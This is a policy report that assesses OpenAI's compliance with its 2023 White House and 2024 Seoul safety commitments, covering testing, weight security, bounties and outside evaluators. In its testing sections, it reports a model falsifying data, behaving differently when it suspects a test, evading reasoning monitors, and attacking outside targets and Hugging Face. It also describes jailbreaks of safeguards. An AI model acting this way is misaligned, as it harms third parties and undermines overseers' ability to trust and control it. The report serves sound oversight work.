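# OpenAI's record on its White House and Seoul voluntary safety commitments

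## What did OpenAI promise, and how has it been scored?

OpenAI has twice joined other AI companies in making public safety promises to governments. On 21 July 2023, it made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, alongside Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, it and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Both lists mainly cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

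A fair verdict on OpenAI has to start from the wording of its promises, because some are narrower than they sound and others are so loose that almost any conduct would satisfy them. It therefore has to distinguish between promises OpenAI broke, promises it kept only in their narrow wording, and promises that can't be judged from public evidence.

### The White House commitments

OpenAI printed the full text in a post called *Moving AI governance forward*. In plain terms, the company promised to:

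1. Red-team its models, which means deliberately trying to make them behave dangerously or badly, using both its own staff and outside experts.
2. Share information with other companies and governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against hackers and insiders.
4. Give outsiders a reason to find and report flaws, for instance through bug bounties.
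5. Help people recognise AI-made audio and images, through watermarks in the content, provenance data attached to the file, or both.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits, its proper uses and its safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats.

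The full text of the White House commitments is narrower than the publicity around it. In the White House fact sheet, preserved in the online policy archive AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies commit to testing their systems "before their release". The full text applies red-teaming to "all major public releases of new models within scope" and gives no deadline. The fact sheet also promises that users will know when content is AI-generated. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written for the research organisation GovAI, that the full text covers only audio and visual content, so it excludes ChatGPT's written answers.

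Where a commitment mentions particular models, the July 2023 text counts only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" as "within scope", and gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among its examples of that frontier. It's unclear what "current" means. If it means July 2023, practically every flagship model since then counts. If it means the time of each release, a new OpenAI model counts only when it is more powerful than everything any company has already released. A model that only matches a rival wouldn't count, and neither would a smaller, cheaper version of an existing one. This ambiguity affects the commitments on red-teaming, weight security and public reporting, but mostly not those on research or information sharing, which aren't about particular models.

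When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) replaced this test with one that is easier to meet. A model is in scope if it is more powerful than the best model the same company has produced, so OpenAI could not use a stronger Google model to put its own new flagship out of scope. The September text is softer in other places, though. Companies need to attend to the listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model copying itself, only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". OpenAI signed the July version and its post carries the July scope, so a strict reader should hold it to that version.

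Both versions also contain an expiry clause. The companies intend the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

Ee and O'Brien noticed a larger gap in the text, which doesn't connect red-teaming results to the decision to release a model. A company could test a model thoroughly, find something alarming, publish the finding and release the model anyway without breaking commitment 1 or 6.

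### What Seoul added

The Seoul commitments partly close that gap. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) required each company to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* exempted companies that had "already done so", and OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023.

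Each company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it chose them and give specific examples. It must assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It must also set out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. The strongest sentence in either document commits companies "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep the risks below the thresholds. The remaining promises, on governance and transparency, are to assign roles and resources for all this, report publicly on how companies carry it out, and explain how outsiders take part, "if at all".

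The company sets its own thresholds, however, and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It may also change its approach later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Openly loosening its framework would therefore not, by itself, break the commitment.

The Seoul commitments also repeat all eight White House commitments in shortened form, as "current best practices" that the signatories affirm. Most of the evidence about OpenAI's testing, security and labelling therefore applies to both documents. The Seoul version omits some details, such as the duty to publish a report for every significant release, but it covers more models. It includes any that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, so it applies to a model that only matches them, which the July 2023 White House text might not cover.

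### Do the promises still stand?

Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments assigned anyone to monitor the companies or set a penalty for failing to comply. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had still not published a framework by November 2025.

The White House commitments have also outlasted the Biden administration, which obtained them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the Trump administration's shift in US policy from Biden's emphasis on risk towards deregulation. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute told FedScoop that he expected companies to face much less pressure to be forthcoming. Still, the end of Biden's executive order on AI did not cancel the companies' own promises, and at least one other signatory, Anthropic, has said it still means to honour them.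 Its co-founder Jack Clark said so when the company took the commitments off its website in early 2025, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

State law is the more plausible trigger for the expiry clause. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires advanced AI developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. It also requires incident reporting and whistleblower protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can monitor and enforce. A second California law, SB 942, requires watermarks and detection tools from 2 August 2026, according to Baker Botts' summary of state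 AI laws.

These laws only partly cover "substantially the same issues" as the White House commitments. They overlap with commitments 5 and 6 and with much of the Seoul text, but nothing in those summaries corresponds to bug bounties, research on societal risks or work on society's greatest challenges. The expiry clause doesn't specify whether one state's law is enough, or who would declare the commitments over. The sensible reading is that they still apply, at least where no such law is in force. OpenAI would gain little by arguing otherwise, because the Seoul text restates the same practices and has no expiry clause.

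*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy brief from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California still has no systematic way to verify compliance with the law and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions.

### OpenAI's 25 points out of 30

No official body monitors whether OpenAI keeps its commitments, so outsiders have scored them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the most thorough assessment so far, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the wording of the text. They then searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and gave a point for each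 indicator where they found enough evidence. For indicators about a specific model, they assessed the company's flagship, which for OpenAI was o1.

OpenAI came first, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%). The average was 53.3%, although Wang and colleagues give it as 52% in their abstract in the conference proceedings.

| Commitment | OpenAI's points | Indicators missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | none |
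| 2. Information sharing | 4 of 4 | none |
| 3. Model weight security | 2 of 3 | insider threat detection program |
| 4. Third-party reporting | 2 of 2 | none |
| 5. Watermarking and provenance | 4 of 4 | none |
| 6. Public reporting | 5 of 7 | limitations; domains of appropriate use |
| 7. Societal-risk research | 3 of 4 | empowering trust and safety teams |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | helping citizens understand the technology |

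One of the indicators Wang and colleagues scored comes from Commitment 3, which includes "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". A company earns the point if it restricts access to authorised people who need it for their work and applies that restriction to the weights specifically. Limits on access to data or code don't count. OpenAI earned the point because it had described AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including model weights, in a 2024 post on securing its research infrastructure. Anthropic had also published an account of its access controls, but it didn't earn the point because the account didn't specifically tie them to model weights.

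The difference between scores of one and zero here is a phrase in a published document, and nobody counted how many people at either company could copy the weights.

The scoring involved judgement as well. Two authors independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which seems generous, since two people who said yes at random 53% of the time would agree on about half of the scores. OpenAI leads Anthropic by one point and Google by two. With an average of seven disputed scores per company, the order of the top three means very little. Scoring disagreements are much less likely to explain the gap between OpenAI and the average.

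Even the average should be read with some care. A company that makes no audio or images automatically got all four points for commitment 5. Commitment 4 lets a company either set up a new bounty or add AI systems to an existing one, but the rubric gives a separate point for each, so a company that kept its word by doing one of them scores only 50%.

### What the score leaves out

Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies deliberately disclosed, excluding leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They also gave credit for a step in the right direction even where a company's other conduct contradicted it. They give the example of Meta, which got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

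The scorers used public disclosures because a company controls what it publishes, and therefore its own score, which they thought fairer when comparing sixteen firms. The companies had also made their promises in public and often professed support for transparency, so judging them on their public record seemed reasonable. Crediting positive steps regardless of other conduct gave the scorers a consistent baseline, and narrow yes-or-no questions left less room for their own opinions.

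But this means the score can be too high or too low. OpenAI may well have had a program for detecting insider threats in 2024; a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate account of one, which OpenAI had not promised to publish under commitment 3. It did promise to publish information under commitment 6, where it lost two points. The o1 system card, the company's report on that model's capabilities and safety tests, described several safety problems but gave no comprehensive account of the model's limitations, and OpenAI's usage policies listed forbidden uses but not suitable ones. Of the five misses, these two come closest to showing a broken promise, though even they depend on how full an account the commitment called for and whether it covered o1.

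The opposite error, awarding a point for a measure that is weaker in practice than on paper, is harder to spot from company documents. Two journalistic reviews from 2024, on the first anniversary of the commitments, help a little. For MIT Technology Review, Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done and got answers from all but Inflection. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the article found progress on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking, but less evidence of information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting. OpenAI's perfect score for information sharing does little to rebut this, because it rests on the company's membership of industry and government forums and its agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute access to its models. These give OpenAI ways to share information but don't show how much it shared.

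Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was harsher and called adherence "patchy". It drew on critics and press reports, which Wang and colleagues left out. One was a Washington Post story that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week. "We basically failed at the process," an OpenAI whistleblower told the Post. The later scoring gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming, based on the o1 system card and OpenAI's network of outside testers, and did not consider GPT-4o.

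The two accounts contradict each other on bug bounties. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety efforts, told Transformer that OpenAI's program excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points because it had expanded the program to include model issues, citing the program's 2023 announcement. That announcement predates Stein-Perlman's complaint, so a later policy change can't explain the contradiction. Stein-Perlman also conceded that a bounty excluding many model problems "arguably complies with the commitment", because the language is so vague. On that view, OpenAI met the narrow wording of commitment 4 but missed most of its purpose.

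The scoring also stopped at the end of 2024, so it leaves out OpenAI's February 2025 progress report and every model since o1. It did not cover the Seoul commitments, which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks separately.

### Two commitments too broad to judge

No one can reach a firm verdict on commitments 7 and 8. Under commitment 7, companies "commit generally" to advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children, but it doesn't specify how much is enough. OpenAI got its point for safety research by writing the Preparedness Framework, which is a company policy. It missed the point for empowering trust and safety teams because the researchers found a Safety and Security Committee but no mention of a trust and safety team by name.

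Commitment 8 is even looser. OpenAI received credit for working with Color Health to speed up cancer patients' access to treatment. Amazon received none for selling AI services to drug developers, because the researchers considered that ordinary business. OpenAI's $2 million AI education fund with Microsoft did not earn the point for public understanding, because its stated purpose covered AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations or impact. None of the sixteen companies earned that point. A slightly different rubric could reverse any of these results, and Wang and colleagues question whether commitments this general are meaningful.

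## Did OpenAI test its models and report the results as promised?

Three of the White House commitments concern how OpenAI tests its models and shares what it finds: red-teaming (commitment 1), information sharing (2) and public reporting (6). In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, OpenAI argued that it had kept them.

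On red-teaming, OpenAI pointed to its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside specialists, research institutions and civil society groups that look for risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. It had also worked with METR and Apollo Research, two independent organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. On information sharing, it cited its August 2024 agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the government standards agency NIST. That institute and its British counterpart had since tested the models o1-preview and o1. OpenAI had also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in July 2023. On public reporting, it listed system cards for DALL·E 3, GPT-4's vision features, GPT-4o, o1, Sora and Operator.

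Nobody seriously disputes that this testing takes place, but people disagree about when outsiders get access, how long they have, what they may publish, and whether OpenAI has issued every report it owed.

Commitment 2 is the simplest to judge, and OpenAI has kept it as written. It asks companies to "work toward" sharing information and to set up or join a forum for doing so, and OpenAI co-founded one the same month. The Forum has since published technical best practices and helped set up a $10 million safety fund. OpenAI's public reports on people misusing its models are better evidence that it shares information. It listed four reports from 2024, which covered state-affiliated hackers and an Iranian influence operation, among other subjects. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's grading of nine AI companies, still counts these regular reports among OpenAI's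 strengths. Outsiders can't check what OpenAI tells rivals and officials in private.

### Release dates and report dates

Commitment 6 sets no deadline for publishing a report. Four releases show how much room that leaves.

| Release | Public release | System card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025, to Pro subscribers | 25 February 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | none |
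| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 |

OpenAI usually does better than the first three rows suggest. It published the system cards for o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the day it released each model.

For GPT-4o, both the report and some of the testing were late. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), METR and Apollo Research did their work after the text version was public. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR dates its GPT-4o assessment to 7 August, one day before OpenAI published the card.

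Other outsiders did test GPT-4o before launch. In a post for the Seoul summit, OpenAI (2024) counted more than 70. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a figure of more than 100, with access "for several months before deployment". But the system card dates this work from early March to late June 2024, and the text model went public in mid-May. Some of the testing therefore took place after the public had the model, though before the launch of later features such as the new voice mode. None of this breaks commitment 1, which sets no deadline for the testing.

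OpenAI kept a carefully worded promise about deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports. In its February 2025 update, the company said it would publish a system card "before we expand access", and it did so as it opened the tool to subscribers on cheaper plans. By then, customers on the $200-a-month plan had been using the tool for three weeks without a published card.

GPT-4.1 is the hardest case to judge. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that it wouldn't get a separate system card because it wasn't a frontier model. Whether that excuse is valid under the July 2023 commitments depends on what "current industry frontier" means in the text.

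If "current" means July 2023, OpenAI owed the public a report on GPT-4.1 and broke commitment 6. GPT-4.1 was clearly stronger than GPT-4, one of the models the text names as marking the frontier at that time. OpenAI itself advertised GPT-4.1 as better across the board than GPT-4o, GPT-4's successor.

If "current" means April 2025, no report was due, because GPT-4.1 wasn't more powerful overall than everything on the market. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro the month before, and OpenAI's own o1 was better at difficult scientific reasoning, although GPT-4.1 beat o1 on some coding tests. The September 2023 wording, which OpenAI didn't sign, leads to the same result, because OpenAI had already produced stronger models. The Seoul commitments don't help a critic much either, since GPT-4.1 probably didn't match the most advanced models and the text doesn't require a report on each release.

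The second reading is more natural, since an industry's frontier moves. It also suits OpenAI well, because OpenAI would have had to publish few reports under it. But OpenAI had published a card for Operator, a browsing agent built on GPT-4o, without first checking whether it was the most powerful system in the world. The fairest finding is that OpenAI kept commitment 6 here only in its narrow wording, and that it departed from its own practice by relying on that wording.

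The card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a great improvement in timing and detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes many unflattering findings, such as that monitors that read the model's written reasoning catch its misbehaviour less reliably than they did its predecessor's. Wang and colleagues had faulted the o1 card for its thin account of the model's limitations, whereas the Astra card discusses the limits of many individual tests. OpenAI has also revised the card since release. It corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test, added caveats to the alignment section and removed a chart it thought confusing. It logged these changes with dates, so readers can at least see that the first version had errors.

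### How long did the testers have?

The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a week. A spokesperson said the company hadn't cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. OpenAI had in effect already conceded part of the criticism eight days after the launch, when it said in its Seoul post that it needed to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches".

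In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that, according to its sources, staff and outside groups now had days to test OpenAI's newest models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled having six months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

That reply has some merit. Automated attacks depend more on computing power than on how many weeks testing lasts, and one measured part of OpenAI's automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. But people still need time to notice something unexpected, work out what caused it and check that a fix holds.

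The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI often ran safety tests on earlier checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, rather than on the version it released. For o3, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey response that outside testers received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. However, METR wrote in its report on o3 that it did its evaluation in a relatively short time and with simple tools.

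The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, had a related problem testing GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the institute's experts needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way to get past the model's safeguards on many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute couldn't run the tests it needed to verify the final version. The institute's testing was useful, but the public had to rely on OpenAI for the most important result, which was whether the fix worked.

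Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for strategic deception and sabotage, and on only two of them did it have high-volume access to a version whose reasoning it could read. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. But at the highest reasoning setting, about half of Astra's runs included a remark that it might be in a test, and a model may behave better when it recognises a possible test. Given this awareness and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

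The UK institute also tested Astra, and its results were less reassuring. It gave the model difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it went after outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. The institute also reported that limited time had made its work on whether monitors could catch Astra less thorough, and that it couldn't complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent.

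Other outside groups' tests covered biology, hacking and resistance to malicious instructions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested versions with and without safeguards. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving flaws in real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testing programme was broad, and OpenAI published the testers' complaints about time alongside their results. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, using evidence up to June 2026, had already ranked OpenAI first of nine companies for risk assessment, partly because of its outside testing, and given it a C+.

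No White House or Seoul commitment sets a minimum testing period, so short tests don't break either set of commitments. But they are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's May 2024 statement that it would add time before major launches. Outsiders can't total the hours OpenAI and its contractors spend testing a model, but the testers who have described their own access give little sign that they got more time.

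### When governments do the testing

The 2024 agreement with the US AI Safety Institute was voluntary, but by mid-2026 the government had a much larger say in releases. The Future of Life Institute reports that GPT-5.6 Sol faced restrictions similar to those on Anthropic's Fable 5, a model the Commerce Department had ordered suspended under export-control powers. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) gives a milder account, in which OpenAI initially limited the release at the government's request. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare argues that the result is, in effect, a licensing system.

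This makes officials more likely to learn about OpenAI's models before the public does, which was part of the purpose of commitment 2. But it also makes the commitment harder to assess. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. And if a company shares information because officials can delay its product, the sharing is weak evidence that it would have kept a voluntary promise.

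### Who controls what the testers publish?

METR takes no payment for its assessments, which limits financial pressure on it, although OpenAI and other companies give it free access to their models. But OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, a condition that applied to no other report on METR's website at the time. The same condition applied to METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top. In exchange, METR could read the model's raw reasoning and use a version without the usual safety restrictions.

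METR made a similar trade for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public facts it could disclose. There's no public sign that OpenAI used its approval to remove a damaging finding, but readers of the report can't rule it out. Commitment 1 requires outside red-teaming but doesn't give the testers any right to publish, so OpenAI can satisfy it while keeping a veto over what they disclose.

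By late 2026 many evaluators wanted more than access to finished models. Over the summer, OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model couldn't have caught this, because it arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company that builds it, and the danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't see by sending the model questions. The White House red-teaming commitment barely covers this problem because it concerns public releases. The Future of Life Institute had urged OpenAI in July to assess the risks of internal use before it became broad, and the Astra card describes new alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it.

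In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further and promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed such pledges from AI companies but warned that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence on decisions.

The first arrangements followed on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They involve four organisations:

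- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice. The terms are in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers and actions. It sets its own priorities within that run.
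- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks on site to review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

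The limits on publication are clearest in Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from a report, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that weakens its conclusions. This right is valuable because it lets readers see where the gaps are.

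Critics said the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluations were very narrow in scope, that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

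Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists but thinks it doesn't meet Altman's commitment, and he seems to be right. An employee who could speak freely only to listed colleagues and couldn't read their messages would not have ordinary employee access. But that pledge was Altman's own, made three years after the White House commitments, and the programme goes well beyond anything in their 2023 text.

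Contact between staff and evaluators was already contentious. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

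Without the messages to METR or the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI had a legitimate reason to protect confidential information, it could still have made its remaining staff more cautious about talking to evaluators. The White House commitments don't settle the matter, because they cover information-sharing about risks among companies and with governments, but give individual employees no right to share that information.

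## Did OpenAI protect its models and label AI-made media as promised?

The public can read much less about how OpenAI protects model weights (commitment 3) than about how it tests models, which it describes in system cards. Fully describing its defences would help people trying to get past them. The commitments to reward outsiders who find flaws (4) and to mark AI-made audio and images (5) are easier to check, since both involve things OpenAI offers to people outside the company.

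### Who can reach the weights?

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI can't switch the copy off. In commitment 3, OpenAI promised to protect the unreleased weights of models in scope by limiting access to people whose jobs require it, running a "robust insider threat detection program", and storing and using the weights in "an appropriately secure environment". The insider programme has to match the protection OpenAI gives its most valuable trade secrets. The text doesn't define "robust" or "appropriately secure".

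OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) describes the company's defences in detail. According to the document, more than one person must approve access to storage that holds model weights, and that access expires unless someone renews it. These controls make a single hijacked account less useful to a thief.

The research computers can also connect only to approved internet addresses, which makes it harder for an intruder to send the weights out. An outside security consultancy tested these defences by trying to break in, but OpenAI did not publish the consultancy's name or findings. OpenAI acknowledged that research sometimes requires exceptions to the rules, with other controls to compensate.

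The post has much less on catching insiders. OpenAI wrote that it had various ways to detect a theft but had "intentionally withheld" the details. This was the duty for which Wang and colleagues found no adequate evidence at the end of 2024.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU rules, goes a little further. In it, OpenAI says it screens and trains employees and contractors, monitors for unusual activity, encrypts the weights and logs access to them. This is only an outline, but it might have been enough to earn OpenAI the missing point.

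News reports differ on staff access. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced* relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had introduced biometric checks, kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, and restricted employees to projects they were cleared for. These changes followed accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models, something that can be done without access to the weights.

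But Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* reports that in 2025 OpenAI laid off members of the team that guarded against theft of its software. OpenAI confirmed the layoffs and said it needed to adapt to a wider set of threats. Without knowing what replaced the team, outsiders can't tell whether protection got better or worse.

By 2026, the models themselves had become part of the security problem. OpenAI began requiring stronger isolation for research jobs that run model-written code after its agents attacked Hugging Face, SecurityWeek reported. Commitment 3 was probably aimed at spies and disloyal employees, but its duty to reduce "the risk of unsanctioned release" is broad enough to cover a model that copies its own weights outside the company.

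### The 2023 break-in

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times report that revealed the incident in July 2024. Executives told staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

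The break-in can't count as a broken promise, because it happened months before OpenAI made the White House commitments. Even afterwards, commitment 3 wouldn't clearly have covered it, since that commitment is about weights and the hacker took conversations. RAND points out in a report on protecting know-how that it is far harder to contain than weights, because a company can keep weights in a few well-guarded places, while know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

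Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical program manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the break-in that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He later said OpenAI had fired him for leaking other information and that the dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

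Another security problem came to light the same month as the Times report. Fortune (2024) reported that ChatGPT's Mac app was storing users' conversations unencrypted on their computers, and OpenAI issued a fix. This privacy flaw didn't expose the weights either.

The break-in still affects how much trust OpenAI's later record deserves. The company kept a serious intrusion from the public for more than a year, and commitment 3 doesn't require it to disclose future ones. A lack of news about stolen weights would therefore be weak evidence that nobody had stolen any.

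### Can anyone check?

OpenAI has a good reason to keep some of this secret, because an employee who knew exactly which downloads set off an alarm could stay just below the limit. OpenAI has disclosed more than most of the White House signatories, which averaged 17% on this commitment in Wang and colleagues' scoring.

The public doesn't need to see the details of OpenAI's security if a trusted auditor can inspect them and publish a verdict. In its governance framework, OpenAI cites certification under ISO 27001, a general standard for information security, and SOC 2 Type II audits, which test whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. It doesn't specify whether either covers the research systems that hold unreleased weights. In its 2024 post, OpenAI called protecting weights "a bespoke security problem" and said a suitable compliance framework would need some customization.

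Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a university project that scores AI developers on openness, gave OpenAI a point for disclosing how it prevents model theft. The evidence was OpenAI's post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, which proposed six measures to complement "the security controls of today". A proposal for new measures is poor evidence about the protections already in place, so the point doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept its promise. Jeffrey Ladish argued in a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that the industry as a whole was falling short, although he thought it could fix this without solving any fundamentally new scientific problem.

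There's decent evidence that OpenAI restricts access to its weights and some evidence that it monitors insiders. Public evidence can't settle whether its defences are "robust" or "appropriately secure".

### Paying people to find flaws

Commitment 4 lets companies either set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" or add AI systems to an existing bug bounty. Only the first option mentions "unsafe behaviors".

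OpenAI already had a bug bounty when it made the promise. It had launched the program in April 2023 on Bugcrowd, a platform that handles reports from security researchers, and paid from $200 for minor flaws to $20,000 for exceptional ones. Researchers could report ordinary security problems, such as a way to log in as someone else or read another user's data, in ChatGPT and in the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.

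OpenAI's bug bounty excluded getting a model to give dangerous instructions. Stanford CRFM's report, which covers the 2025 model o3, still lists jailbreaks and other "model safety" issues as outside the program. This supports Zach Stein-Perlman's complaint about the bounty and casts doubt on the two points Wang and colleagues awarded for it.

Even so, the program met the second option because it covered ChatGPT, which is an AI system. OpenAI met the narrow wording of its promise, but this program paid nothing for flaws specific to AI. In its February 2025 progress report, OpenAI also mentioned testing its models on public "jailbreak arenas", where outsiders compete to get past safeguards. These are closer to the contests in the first option, but OpenAI gave no details of any prizes.

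A later bounty directly targeted dangerous model behaviour. From 23 April to 22 June 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer all of OpenAI's five biological safety questions. It could also pay smaller amounts for partial success. The Future of Life Institute describes the program as public, but participants needed an invitation or a successful application. They also had to accept a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications.

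This bounty clearly satisfied the first option while it ran, because OpenAI offered a prize for reporting unsafe behaviour. The commitment doesn't require open entry or a minimum payment, and its phrase "responsible disclosure" can reasonably mean keeping a working jailbreak for biological weapons questions private. The nondisclosure agreement is harder to justify once OpenAI has fixed a flaw, since it still prevents participants from explaining what they found.

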